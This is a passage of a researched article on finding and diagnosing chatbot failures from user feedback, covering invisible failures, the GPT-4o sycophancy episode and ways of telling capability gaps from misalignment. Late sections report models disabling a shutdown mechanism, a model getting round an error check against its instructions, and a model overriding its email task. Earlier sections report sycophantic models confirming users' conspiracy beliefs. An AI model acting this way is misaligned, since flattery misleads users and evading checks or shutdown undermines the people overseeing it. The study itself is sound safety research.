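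Conversations in which the student sent at least one follow-up message failed 30 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent of single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty, not engagement. But a developer who flagged every conversation with a follow-up would have caught about 36 of the 45 failures, along with more than 80 conversations that went well. Some tasks also need more messages whether or not they succeed. Students sent follow-ups in 80 per cent of coding conversations, compared with 31 per cent of brainstorming conversations.

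The researchers asked the students to choose and report conversations worth reflecting on, so the 45 failures are better evidence of what kinds of things go wrong than of how often they do.

### Ratings compared with words

A thumbs-down is the simplest kind of complaint. It differs from the other signals in how many conversations it covers, what it costs and what it means:

| Signal | Coverage | Cost | What a developer learns |
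|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Perhaps 1 to 3 per cent of users ever give one | Almost nothing | Whether the user liked the answer, but not why |
| Feedback in messages | From about 13 per cent of longer WildChat conversations to nearly all, depending on the definition | A model has to read every conversation, and it makes many mistakes | Often the reason, and sometimes the correct answer |
| Written note on the outcome | Only people who agree to write one | Users' time and researchers' reading | What the user wanted and whether they got it |

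Ratings can miss failures even when every user gives one. Every report in the MonitrLLM study included a rating, but only about 12 of the 194 conversations scored 1 or 2. Even if all of these were failures, treating low scores as a thumbs-down would have found only about 12 of the 45 failures. About 27 more conversations scored 3, so at least about six failures must have received a 4 or 5. The students may have been rating the help they got as a whole, or being generous to a tool that had nearly succeeded.

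Ratings may be most useful for training a model to recognize dissatisfaction in users' wording, as Shi and colleagues did. Developers can then look for the same signs in unrated conversations, though these signs will mostly reflect the tastes of the few users who give ratings.

### Complaints that mislead

Users can reject a correct answer. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia, be told Canberra, and reply, "No, it's Sydney." Every scheme described above would count this as a correction, even though the user is dissatisfied with an answer that was right. Pooling many users' reactions worked for Alexa because customers know which song they wanted, but it works less well for facts because thousands of people can share the same wrong belief. The developer has to check the answer against a reliable source before counting the complaint, and especially before training on it,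 or the model may learn to defer to users who are wrong.

Rephrasing out of curiosity is harder to recognise. A user who asks why the sky is blue, gets a good explanation, and then asks for one suited to a five-year-old has reworded the request even though the model didn't fail. Hassan and colleagues' distinction helps here because the second message raises a new aspect of the subject instead of repeating the first. It doesn't help when a user sends the same question twice to see if the answer changes. That may be fairly common in LMSYS-Chat-1M, since Liu and colleagues note that people used the site where the data was collected mainly to evaluate models.

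Other people reword a request because they have spotted a flaw in it. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied questions that Bing asked in response to unclear searches, such as which version of Windows the user meant. Over ten times as many people chose Windows 10 as any other version, and the researchers think that such users had one meaning in mind and noticed the ambiguity only after sending the query. In a chat log, their second attempt would look like a reaction to a bad answer. The developer might still learn from it that the model should have asked a clarifying question.

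Finally, a user's anger doesn't show whether a refusal was a mistake. The man with insomnia might swear at the model for refusing to forge his doctor's letter, which is what the developer intended, or just as loudly for needlessly refusing to tell him which pills are dangerous to combine with his tablets. Judged by tone alone, both refusals would rank among the worst failures in the log, so the developer still has to check each request against its policy.

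Praise can be equally misleading. Liu and colleagues read messages that had led to positive feedback and found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused. Shi and colleagues guarded against learning from such users by filtering out some conversations and instructing the model that wrote the improved answers to make them safe. These measures might stop a model from learning to forge letters, but unless the filter caught the man's conversation, it would still count as dissatisfied.

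## Failures that users do not notice, or even welcome

Complaints, corrections and rephrasings reveal only the failures that users react to. Library patrons who received a wrong answer often left satisfied, and someone who believes an AI model's wrong answer has no reason to complain either.

An *invisible failure* is one the user doesn't overtly react to. Suppose an assistant writes a script to rename holiday photographs, and the script sorts them by the wrong date and also deletes the record of where each was taken. If the user writes back about the dates but never mentions the locations, the first failure is visible, the second is invisible, and the conversation as a whole is a *mixed failure*. These terms describe only what appears in the log. The user may never have checked the locations, or she may have noticed they were gone and decided it wasn't worth another message.

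### What the AI judges found

Potts and Sudhof's AI judges found a failure in 62,557 of 100,000 WildChat conversations. The failure was invisible in 79 per cent of these, visible in 12 per cent and mixed in 9 per cent, so users reacted to something in only about one failed conversation in five.

The annotation has two stages, which Potts and Sudhof (2026) describe again in a follow-up paper, *A paradox of AI fluency*:

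1. Three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately read each conversation and tag signs of good or bad quality, such as a factual error or a user repeating a request. The models wrote the tagging instructions themselves over several rounds, with guidance from the researchers.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, which is also one of the three taggers, uses the tags to decide whether the conversation failed and whether the user showed it. It then assigns any invisible or mixed failure to one or more of eight types.

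The types have rather theatrical names, but most of them are familiar from everyday use:

- *Confidence trap*: the model states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it.
- *Silent mismatch*: the model gives a plausible answer to a different question. Someone asks how to stop taking a tablet safely and gets clear instructions for taking it.
- *Drift*: the conversation loses touch with the request. Someone wants a short packing list and ends up with an essay on choosing luggage.
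- *Death spiral*: the user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps producing much the same answer.
- *Contradiction unravel*: the model reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change.
- *Walkaway*: the user stops replying while the problem is still unsolved.
- *Partial recovery*: the user or the model catches an error, but the repair is incomplete. The script now gets the dates right and still loses the locations.
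- *Mystery failure*: the user didn't get what they wanted, and none of the other types explains why.

The judge labelled one real conversation both a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel. A user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model answered Baltimore. When the user asked for numbers, the model gave 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago, and it eventually named Chicago as the city with the most homicides. The model never acknowledged the change, and the user never objected. The user may well have worked out the right answer from the numbers, but a developer who searched the log for complaints would not have found the error.

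The types of failure also differ by subject. Among the ten most common domains, visible failures were unusually common only in software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because code is easy to check and programmers are often experts who will argue with the model. Drift was unusually common in creative writing and design, as were mystery failures in creative writing, content production and questions about personal life. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore learn much more about broken code than about bad diet advice.

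### How much of the count to believe

Nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted, so there is no independent record of which conversations failed. In one conversation that the judges counted as a failure, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for running the first meeting of a group of colleagues. The model wrote generic directions, went over the limit, and didn't ask about the teacher's subject or year group. Those are faults, but a teacher in a hurry might have trimmed the text and used it happily.

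Agreement between the judges cannot make up for this, because they agreed most when both read the same summary of signals and so shared any mistakes in it.

A bigger problem is the many conversations with only one exchange. Some of these users may have left because they got what they needed, which is called good abandonment. If the answer was bad, the failure counts as invisible more or less by definition, because the user sent no later message that could show a reaction.

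An earlier version of the study put the invisible share at 78 per cent for all failures and 54.7 per cent for those in conversations with more than one exchange. Since all failures in single exchanges are invisible, about 51 of every 100 failures must be in single exchanges for both figures to hold. The other 49 are in longer conversations, and about 27 of those are invisible. So around two-thirds of the invisible failures come from people who never sent a second message.

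Across all conversations, nearly three-quarters of the invisible failures would have to be false alarms to overturn the claim that most failures are invisible, even if every visible and mixed failure is real. In the longer conversations, 17 per cent would be enough, and two judges working from the transcripts disagreed about 14 per cent of conversations. It seems safer to conclude that users leave about half of the failures in longer conversations unremarked, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on complaints. The judges also miss some failures, such as the one involving the man who never mentioned his tablets.

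The overall failure rate of 62.6 per cent is less reliable, at least as a guide to current models. Potts and Sudhof had three newer models answer 2,000 of the WildChat prompts. The original answers had failed 41.7 per cent of the time, and the new ones failed less than 10 per cent of the time. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that finding is less useful than the fall in failures, because no real user replied to the new answers and so we can't tell whether people would have noticed.

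A single prompt that went viral in 2023 may also have inflated the original rate. It told the chatbot to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney, and the results often did not match what the user had specified. Potts and Sudhof found 4,335 examples in their follow-up sample. All date from before October 2024 and make up about a quarter of the sample up to then. The original 100,000 conversations come from the same collection and an overlapping period, so they may contain thousands of copies of the same failure.

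### Users who push back

The follow-up study asks which users react when something goes wrong. It covers about 1,000 English conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. An AI judge rated each one for the user's *fluency*, meaning their skill at working with the model. The researchers set aside the Midjourney prompts and a second odd group, which left 20,969 conversations. The judges found failures in 24 per cent of conversations with the least fluent users and 64 per cent of those with the most fluent. But 85.6 per cent of the first group's failures were invisible, against 22.1 per cent of the second group's. In round numbers:

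| Per 1,000 conversations | All failures | Invisible | With some visible reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least fluent users | 240 | 205 | 35 |
| Most fluent users | 640 | 141 | 499 |

The judges counted fewer than three times as many failures for the most fluent users, who also set harder tasks (average complexity 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5). A developer who counted only reactions would conclude that these users met 14 times as many failures.

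Part of this result is circular. The judge rated fluency from the same transcript, with instructions to count refining a request as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign against it. A user who objects to a bad answer is therefore more likely to be rated fluent, and the objection also makes the failure visible. In Potts and Sudhof's regression, fluency still predicted visibility after controlling for conversation length, task complexity and the number of fluent behaviors. These controls help, but they cannot remove a link built into the labels. The ratings also apply to conversations rather than people, and the same person might argue with the model about code but accept whatever it writes about a rash.

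Even so, with no change in the model's quality, complaints will rise if a product attracts more assertive users and fall if it spreads to people who accept whatever they get.

### Searching for more of the same failure

A developer who finds one invisible failure will want to find others like it. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) found this surprisingly difficult. It tested search systems on 507,729 English WildChat conversations from 2025, using 40 descriptions of ways a model can fail, each with about 22 known matching conversations on average.

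One description covers conversations in which the model contradicts itself about whether it can make pictures. In a matching conversation, the model offers to create images, then says it can't when the user requests a gorilla with a pencil for a torso. In a non-matching conversation, the user asks whether the model can generate images and it consistently says no. Both conversations use many of the same words. The failure in the first is a contradiction between two messages, and nobody in the conversation points it out.

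The researchers measured what share of the known matches appeared in the first 100 results:

| Method | Matches in the first 100 results |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.5% |
| Best search by meaning (Google's Gemini Embedding 2) | 25.6% |
| AI agent that reads results and searches again | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 ranking a pool that already contains every known match | 83.7% |

Search by meaning converts each conversation into a list of numbers in advance, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. This works well for finding conversations on a topic, but a conversation about pictures gets much the same numbers whether or not the model contradicted itself.

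For the last row, the researchers put the answers into the pool, so it is not a search method. It shows that a strong model can usually recognise these failures when it reads them, so the hard part is deciding which conversations to read. But Tchuindjo and colleagues designed the test to exclude easy verbal clues, and failures that end in "sorry, my mistake" would be much easier to find. Models from the GPT-5 family also wrote the answer key, which may have made it easier for GPT-5.2 to agree with it.

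A developer can avoid this problem by having a model read every conversation once and store a label for each. The researchers made their answer key this way, using a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, which read the whole collection and flagged 14,743 conversations. But the labels cover only what the developer thought to ask about, so a developer who later wants to look for a new kind of failure may have to pay for another pass over half a million conversations.

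Those 14,743 conversations are 2.9 per cent of the collection, far below the 62.6 per cent that Potts and Sudhof's judges found in older WildChat data. Newer models must explain some of the difference. The small model also checked for a narrower set of faults, mainly departures from the user's instructions, and it probably missed some. Unusual automated traffic explains little of the difference. Potts and Sudhof estimate that over 200,000 conversations in the larger WildChat release come from what looks like one automated agent in a game's group chat. Even if all of those were in the collection and none were flagged, the rate among the rest would still be under 5 per cent.

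### The update that users liked

Users even praise some failures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

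OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and added more recent data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

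Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an experiment seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results, and it decided to release the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

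The evidence does not establish that thumbs ratings caused the episode. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it reports no comparison with a version of the update trained without the ratings. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in general. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, went further and argued that using thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

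OpenAI's decision to release the model is better evidence than its training that users' approval can miss a failure. Whatever made the model sycophantic, users' approval did not expose the problem. OpenAI had used approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so the second use was unlikely to correct a bias in the first.

### Harmful conversations with high ratings

A study led by Anthropic suggests that the problem is not confined to one bad update. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could leave a person worse at running their own life. They call this *disempowerment potential* and divide it into three kinds:

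- *Reality distortion*: the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In some cases, the model told users who suspected a conspiracy against them that everyday events "CONFIRMED" it.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands moral judgments to the model, for example by asking whether a partner is abusive and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions or actions. Some people had the model script their romantic messages word for word, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

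Severe disempowerment potential was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, some form of disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Users complain most readily in conversations about software, so failures from those conversations dominate complaint logs even though this kind of harm is least common there.

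The team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. Ratings fell well below average where users had handed over moral judgments or actions to the model. Some of these users had sent a message that the model drafted and then written things like "I regretted it instantly". But ratings stayed above average where users had come to believe something false. Most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret, although some had ended relationships or lost money.

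The fall in ratings for actions and judgments is not very surprising, because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more troubling. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when someone regrets a message the next day, but it would do little for a person who still believes in the conspiracy and is grateful to the model for uncovering it.

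Sharma and colleagues are careful about what they conclude from the ratings. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who leave ratings are also not typical users. Conversations with potential for harm don't always lead to harm, and many of those who asked for help with a difficult message presumably sent it and were glad they had. The ratings show that a thumbs-up is no evidence of safety in these conversations, but they don't show that users prefer harmful answers to good ones.

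#### What a preference model rewards

Sharma and colleagues ran an approximate test of whether training on approval makes a model more disempowering. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as a reward signal. The team had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a disempowering reply would be tempting, and kept the 360 that most reliably produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model selected the highest-scoring one from a smaller or larger number of them. Its scores influence the result more when there are more replies to choose from, so varying the number imitates light or heavy training without training a model.

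If the preference model rewarded disempowering replies, they should have become more common as it had more replies to choose from. Their frequency didn't change much, so the preference model was making Claude neither more nor less prone to this kind of harm.

This is only indirect evidence about user approval. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, so it should be less likely to favor replies that merely please the user than a model trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Picking the best of 32 replies also optimizes much less strongly than a full training run, which can teach a model ways of pleasing people that appear in none of the 32 replies.

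### Fewer complaints, more harm

A model can draw fewer complaints because it fails less often or because it fails in ways that people don't mind or don't notice, and a count of complaints cannot distinguish between the two.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 conversations fail and users complain about 21 of them, roughly the share that drew some reaction in the WildChat study. One new version of the model fixes ten of the failures users complained about, leaving 90 failures and 11 complaints. Another version fixes none and introduces 15 new errors, but its answers sound so confident that nobody notices the new errors and ten users who would have objected now give in. This version has 115 failures but also only 11 complaints. Sounding confident is often easier than being right, and if that makes the second version easier to reach by training, then training against complaints will tend to produce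 it.

Feedback is still useful for finding failures. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is a good reason to read a conversation. If somebody then checks the answer independently and the developer trains on a corrected version, training does not reward the model for pleasing users with a bad answer. The GPT-4o episode supports using feedback to find failures rather than as the training target, because user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it discovered the problem.

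Keeping the two roles apart is hard. A company might never train on ratings but still release whichever candidate version draws the fewest complaints. It would then be choosing among whole models as the preference model chose among Claude's replies, and enough rounds of this could favor a version that sounds sure of itself. The check on a new version has to include something that users' approval can't influence, such as questions with known answers or a sycophancy test like the one OpenAI has since added to its release process.

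A search that starts from complaints also misses failures in conversations that users enjoyed. To find them, a developer has to read some conversations that got no reaction and some that got a thumbs-up, especially those about relationships and health, where Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential well above average.

Developers should sometimes want more complaints. Potts and Sudhof advise designers to encourage users to question and refine the model's answers, and acknowledge that this may leave users less satisfied in the moment. If this works, some of the failures that users now accept in silence will appear in the log as objections, and a team that judges quality by the number of complaints will think the product has got worse.

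## Telling a capability gap from misalignment

After finding a failure, a developer needs to work out what caused it, because different causes need different fixes. Training a model on more medical text won't help a user whose uploaded file never reached the model. Librarians similarly had to work out why patrons left without the book they came for.

### Kantor's branching method

In the 1970s, Paul Kantor of Case Western Reserve University in Ohio developed *branching analysis*, which treats a search for a particular book as a series of barriers and counts how many searches get past each one. Saracevic, Shaw and Kantor (1977), in *Causes and Dynamics of User Frustration in an Academic Library*, applied it to the university's science and technology library. For six days in April 1972, researchers at the catalogue asked people which books they wanted, and asked again on their way out whether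 they had found them. They then traced the books that people had failed to get. Of 423 requests, 203 succeeded:

| Barrier | Requests that reached it | Stopped there | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the library own the book? | 423 | 52 | 87.7% |
| Is it free, not on loan or in use? | 371 | 85 | 77.1% |
| Is it in its proper place? | 286 | 31 | 89.2% |
| Does the user find it? | 255 | 52 | 79.6% |

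Let *W* be the number of requests, *V* the number for books the library owns, *U* the number of those that are also free, *T* the number of those that are also in place, and *S* the number of successes. Then:

*S*/*W* = *V*/*W* × *U*/*V* × *T*/*U* × *S*/*T*

On the right, *V*, *U* and *T* cancel out and leave *S*/*W*. With the figures from 1972, 0.877 × 0.771 × 0.892 × 0.796 = 0.480, so 48 per cent of requests succeeded.

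This formula is always true, because each rate covers only the requests that reached that barrier. To predict the effect of a repair, we must also assume that the barriers act independently. Suppose the library had bought all 52 missing books. The requests for them would still have had to pass the other three barriers. At the usual rates, about 55 per cent (0.771 × 0.892 × 0.796) would have done so, adding about 28 successes.

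The library later tested a repair of this kind by cutting loans from a whole semester to four weeks. In November 1974, 87 per cent of requests passed the loan barrier, up from 77. With the new rate, the 1972 formula predicts an overall success rate of 54 per cent, and the actual rate was 56, within the margin of error. But Saracevic and colleagues note that the books most in demand go missing most often. The same books are presumably out on loan most often, so the barriers can't be entirely independent.

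### What the order of the barriers assumes

Each failed request counts only against the first barrier that stopped it, so nobody learned whether the people who wanted the 52 unowned books could have found them on the shelf if the library had owned them. In a library, logic mostly fixes the order of the barriers, because the library must own a book before it can shelve it correctly.

Some barriers could go in either order, though. *Material Availability* (Ciliberti, Casserly and colleagues, 1987) added two barriers at a college in New Jersey, wrong references and mistakes with the catalogue. Of 211 searches for a particular book, 107 succeeded. Mistakes with the catalogue stopped 15, and loans stopped another 15. If someone copied the wrong shelf number for a book that was also on loan, the search counted as a catalogue mistake because that barrier came first. It would have counted as a loan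 failure if the researchers had checked for loans first.

The choice of barriers also varies. Nisonger's *A Review and Analysis of Library Availability Studies* covers more than fifty such investigations and lists several sets of barriers. Overall, loans caused 27 per cent of the failures, missing purchases 25 per cent, users 25 per cent and the library's own operations 19 per cent. No single barrier stood out, so a library couldn't assume the cause without a diagnosis.

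Even "user error" was a debatable label. In the Ohio library, "Geology" above a shelf number meant that the book was in the Geology Department. Saracevic and colleagues accept that the library was partly responsible when people misunderstood such codes. AI developers have the same difficulty deciding whether a failure on an unclear request is the user's error, because a model can often ask what the user means.

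### Six barriers for an AI model

A developer could adapt the method to a chat assistant as follows. This scheme is an illustration and is not based on measured pass rates.

| Barrier | Test | Result that points to this barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Send the same request to the model without the surrounding product | The model now succeeds |
| Unclear request | Reword the request to say what the user meant | The model now succeeds |
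| Developer's policy | Compare the request with the policy | The policy forbids it |
| Missing information or tool | Supply the fact, file or tool | The model now succeeds |
| Missing ability | Ask many times in different ways, then try a stronger model | This model keeps failing and the stronger one succeeds |
| Ability present but not used as intended | Change the instructions without giving away any of the answer | The same model now succeeds |

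The order matters because a test of ability means little if the model never received the request or lacked a file it needed. The order is less rigid than in a library, since a request can be both unclear and forbidden. Small losses also add up, as six barriers that each let 95 per cent of requests through would together stop about 26 per cent.

A man asks what causes insomnia without mentioning his new blood-pressure tablets, and the list of causes he gets leaves them out. The developer first sends his question to the model directly. If the model gives the same list, the product's software is probably not at fault. Next, the developer adds the name of the tablets and the date he started them. If the model now suggests the tablets as a cause, it had the medical knowledge and lacked only the facts about him. Finally, the developer restores the original question and instructs the model to ask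 about medicines before answering health questions. If it asks, it was able to do so the first time. Whether its failure to ask was misalignment then depends on whether the developer had wanted it to ask.

A repair that seems to work needs to be tested against a comparison, because the model might have succeeded without it. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that three models each answered at least 35 per cent of questions in one collection correctly even when the documents they received didn't contain enough information. A developer who supplies a missing document should therefore run the request as many times without the document as with it.

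### Faults in the software around the model

Users who report that a model has failed may really have found a fault in something else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied problems reported by people who run open models on their own machines. They took all 5,302 reports from the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models up to April 2025, kept those containing words such as "error" or "crash", and read through these until they had 705 confirmed failures. Two researchers labelled each one independently:

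| Cause | All failures | Failures where the program ran but behaved wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as incompatible software or too little memory | 320 | 69 |
| User's configuration or misuse of the interface | 181 | 70 |
| Data, mostly problems with low-precision number formats | 83 | 37 |
| Bugs in the model's code or text processing | 101 | 63 |
| Unknown | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 705 | 239 |

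The environment and the user's configuration caused 71 per cent of all failures, and even 58 per cent of those in which the program ran but behaved wrongly, for example by producing nonsense or repeating itself. One reasoning model failed to enter its reasoning mode properly because an update to its *tokenizer*, which splits text into the pieces a model processes, didn't work with the software running the model. A user could easily have mistaken this for a lack of intelligence.

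These shares don't apply to a hosted chat assistant, because its developer manages the machines. People also report crashes on GitHub far more readily than wrong answers about history, and the list of causes has no category for a model that lacks knowledge or acts against the user's wishes. The study is good evidence that strange output often has a mundane cause, but it can't show how often models are incapable or misaligned.

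Hosted products do have software faults of their own. In March and April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the agent respond faster.
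- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for over an hour. From then on, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt the quality of code in combination with other changes to the instructions.

The direct interface that other companies use to reach the model was unaffected, so comparing it with the product would have suggested that the product was at fault. At first, though, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Engineers investigated the instructions by removing lines one at a time and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

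### Missing ability or missing access

With the software ruled out, asking the same question many times shows whether an error is consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this at least 30 times for most questions and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error due to variance. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 24 times out of 30 and picks the same wrong option the other six times. With squared error, bias² is 0.08 and variance is 0.32, so 80 per cent of the error is due to variance. If it picks the same wrong option all 30 times, all of the error is due to bias.

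Hägele and colleagues tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. They associate consistent errors with misalignment and inconsistent ones with accidents. This seems too simple for diagnosing a single failure. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give it 30 times out of 30 without being misaligned. Repeating a query is more informative when some attempts succeed, because the model then has at least part of the ability.

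How often a model must succeed to count as able is partly a matter of choice. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) classifies a question as solvable if a model gets it right in more than half of its attempts. By that standard, in 3.4 per cent of cases Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused a question it could solve, and in 20 per cent it answered one it couldn't. The refusals clearly show unused ability. The answers to questions it couldn't solve involve both a capability gap and a failure to abstain, so teaching the model to abstain will not close the gap.

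#### Facts a model has but cannot recall

A model that gets a fact wrong may have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it, even when the error looks like a plain capability gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to just before the answer and asking it to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article, two of them in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

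OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they couldn't reason first. Across models, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. Letting the model think longer may fix such failures better than adding training data.

The definitions somewhat widen the gap between stored and recalled facts, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. Famous facts on Wikipedia are also easier to learn than, say, a small company's returns policy, so the stored share would be lower for much of what people ask.

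Giving a model the missing fact doesn't always help. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 cases in which four small models failed despite having a passage that contained the answer. Most often the model wrote something unrelated to the passage, and the largest model refused or hedged in 24 per cent of its failures. Adding more documents will do little in such cases, because the model either can't use them or can but doesn't.

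Trying a stronger model on the same task can help tell a capability gap from misalignment. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability, although a stronger model may also succeed because it is more inclined to check its work.

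### When an unused ability is misalignment

Calling a model misaligned requires showing more than that it could have done better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, proposed treating a model as misaligned if it produces one thing when the user would prefer another, and is capable both of producing what the user wants and of telling when the user wants it. "Capable" includes anything that a better prompt or a little extra training would bring out.

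Codex seemed to meet both conditions. The researchers showed it three solved programming problems and then asked it to solve a new one. When the earlier solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, even though it had the same ability in both cases. Telling it to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little, and the gap was larger in larger models. Codex had learned to continue text in the same style, which isn't what a programmer wants from an assistant.

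That argument rests partly on the researchers' assumption that a little training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction, but they did not report trying it. They also considered whether the buggy examples might have confused Codex, but thought this unlikely because its training data was full of similar bugs.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate why models misbehave, defines misalignment more strictly. A harmful action is misalignment if the model knew it went against the user's intent, and a mistake if the model didn't realise. The distinction affects which fix will work, because a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should stop a confused model, but a model deliberately evading control may find a way around it.

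The post lists ten cases of alarming behavior that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow shutdown. The behavior, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems.

Another investigation ended less neatly. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, had to add an automatic error check to some code and save its changes, but existing errors in the code blocked it from saving. In 13 per cent of runs, it got around the check against its instructions instead of fixing the errors. The researchers tried several tests:

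- They reduced the number of errors, and the model took the shortcut less often, as it would if it were avoiding work.
- They asked it what someone else should do in that situation, and it never recommended leaving the errors, so it hadn't misunderstood the task.
- They let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. It didn't choose a narrower review after taking the shortcut, so they found no sign of a cover-up.

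They concluded that the model was lazy but had no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove. This is probably misalignment by the Codex definition, because the model could have fixed the errors and its instructions were clear. Misalignment is unproven under the stricter definition, and the model may have behaved well in the last test only because it recognised that it was being tested.

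The usual procedure, set out in *Model Incrimination*, is to read the model's written reasoning for possible explanations and then test them by changing the situation. Reading the reasoning alone isn't reliable. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied a model that was only supposed to improve a funding email but sometimes warned investors about the company's surveillance work. Removing the ethically troubling material cut the warnings from 65 to 35 per cent of runs, the largest effect of any single change, even though ethics wasn't the reason the model gave most often. Changing a prompt can also alter more than the researcher intends, so they recommend checking whether several different methods agree.

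### Using worsening moods to find misalignment

Such investigations take too long to run on every conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to choose conversations and make a first diagnosis. The judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They look for users whose mood gets worse and consider whether misaligned behavior by ChatGPT might have contributed. For each problem, the judge explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence, describes the apparent effect on the user, and scores the severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe). Models then group the cases into themes.

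Some of the cases are errors. A user who had just felt an earthquake asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently described a different, weaker one. It then repeatedly insisted there had been no recent earthquake in the user's area. Other cases are irritations, such as a model ending eight messages in a row by offering to take the obvious next step instead of taking it.

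At a user's request, ChatGPT polished a message begging someone for a gift card, which may have been a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because it misattributed the distress in the draft to the user. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch and classes the case mainly as misuse by a person.

#### Twice as likely, but how likely?

Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to review, but the ratio doesn't show how many of these conversations contain a violation.

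Suppose mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and these contain violations at twice the rate of the other 9,000:

| Violation rate in the other 9,000 | Violations among the 1,000 flagged | Violations among the other 9,000 |
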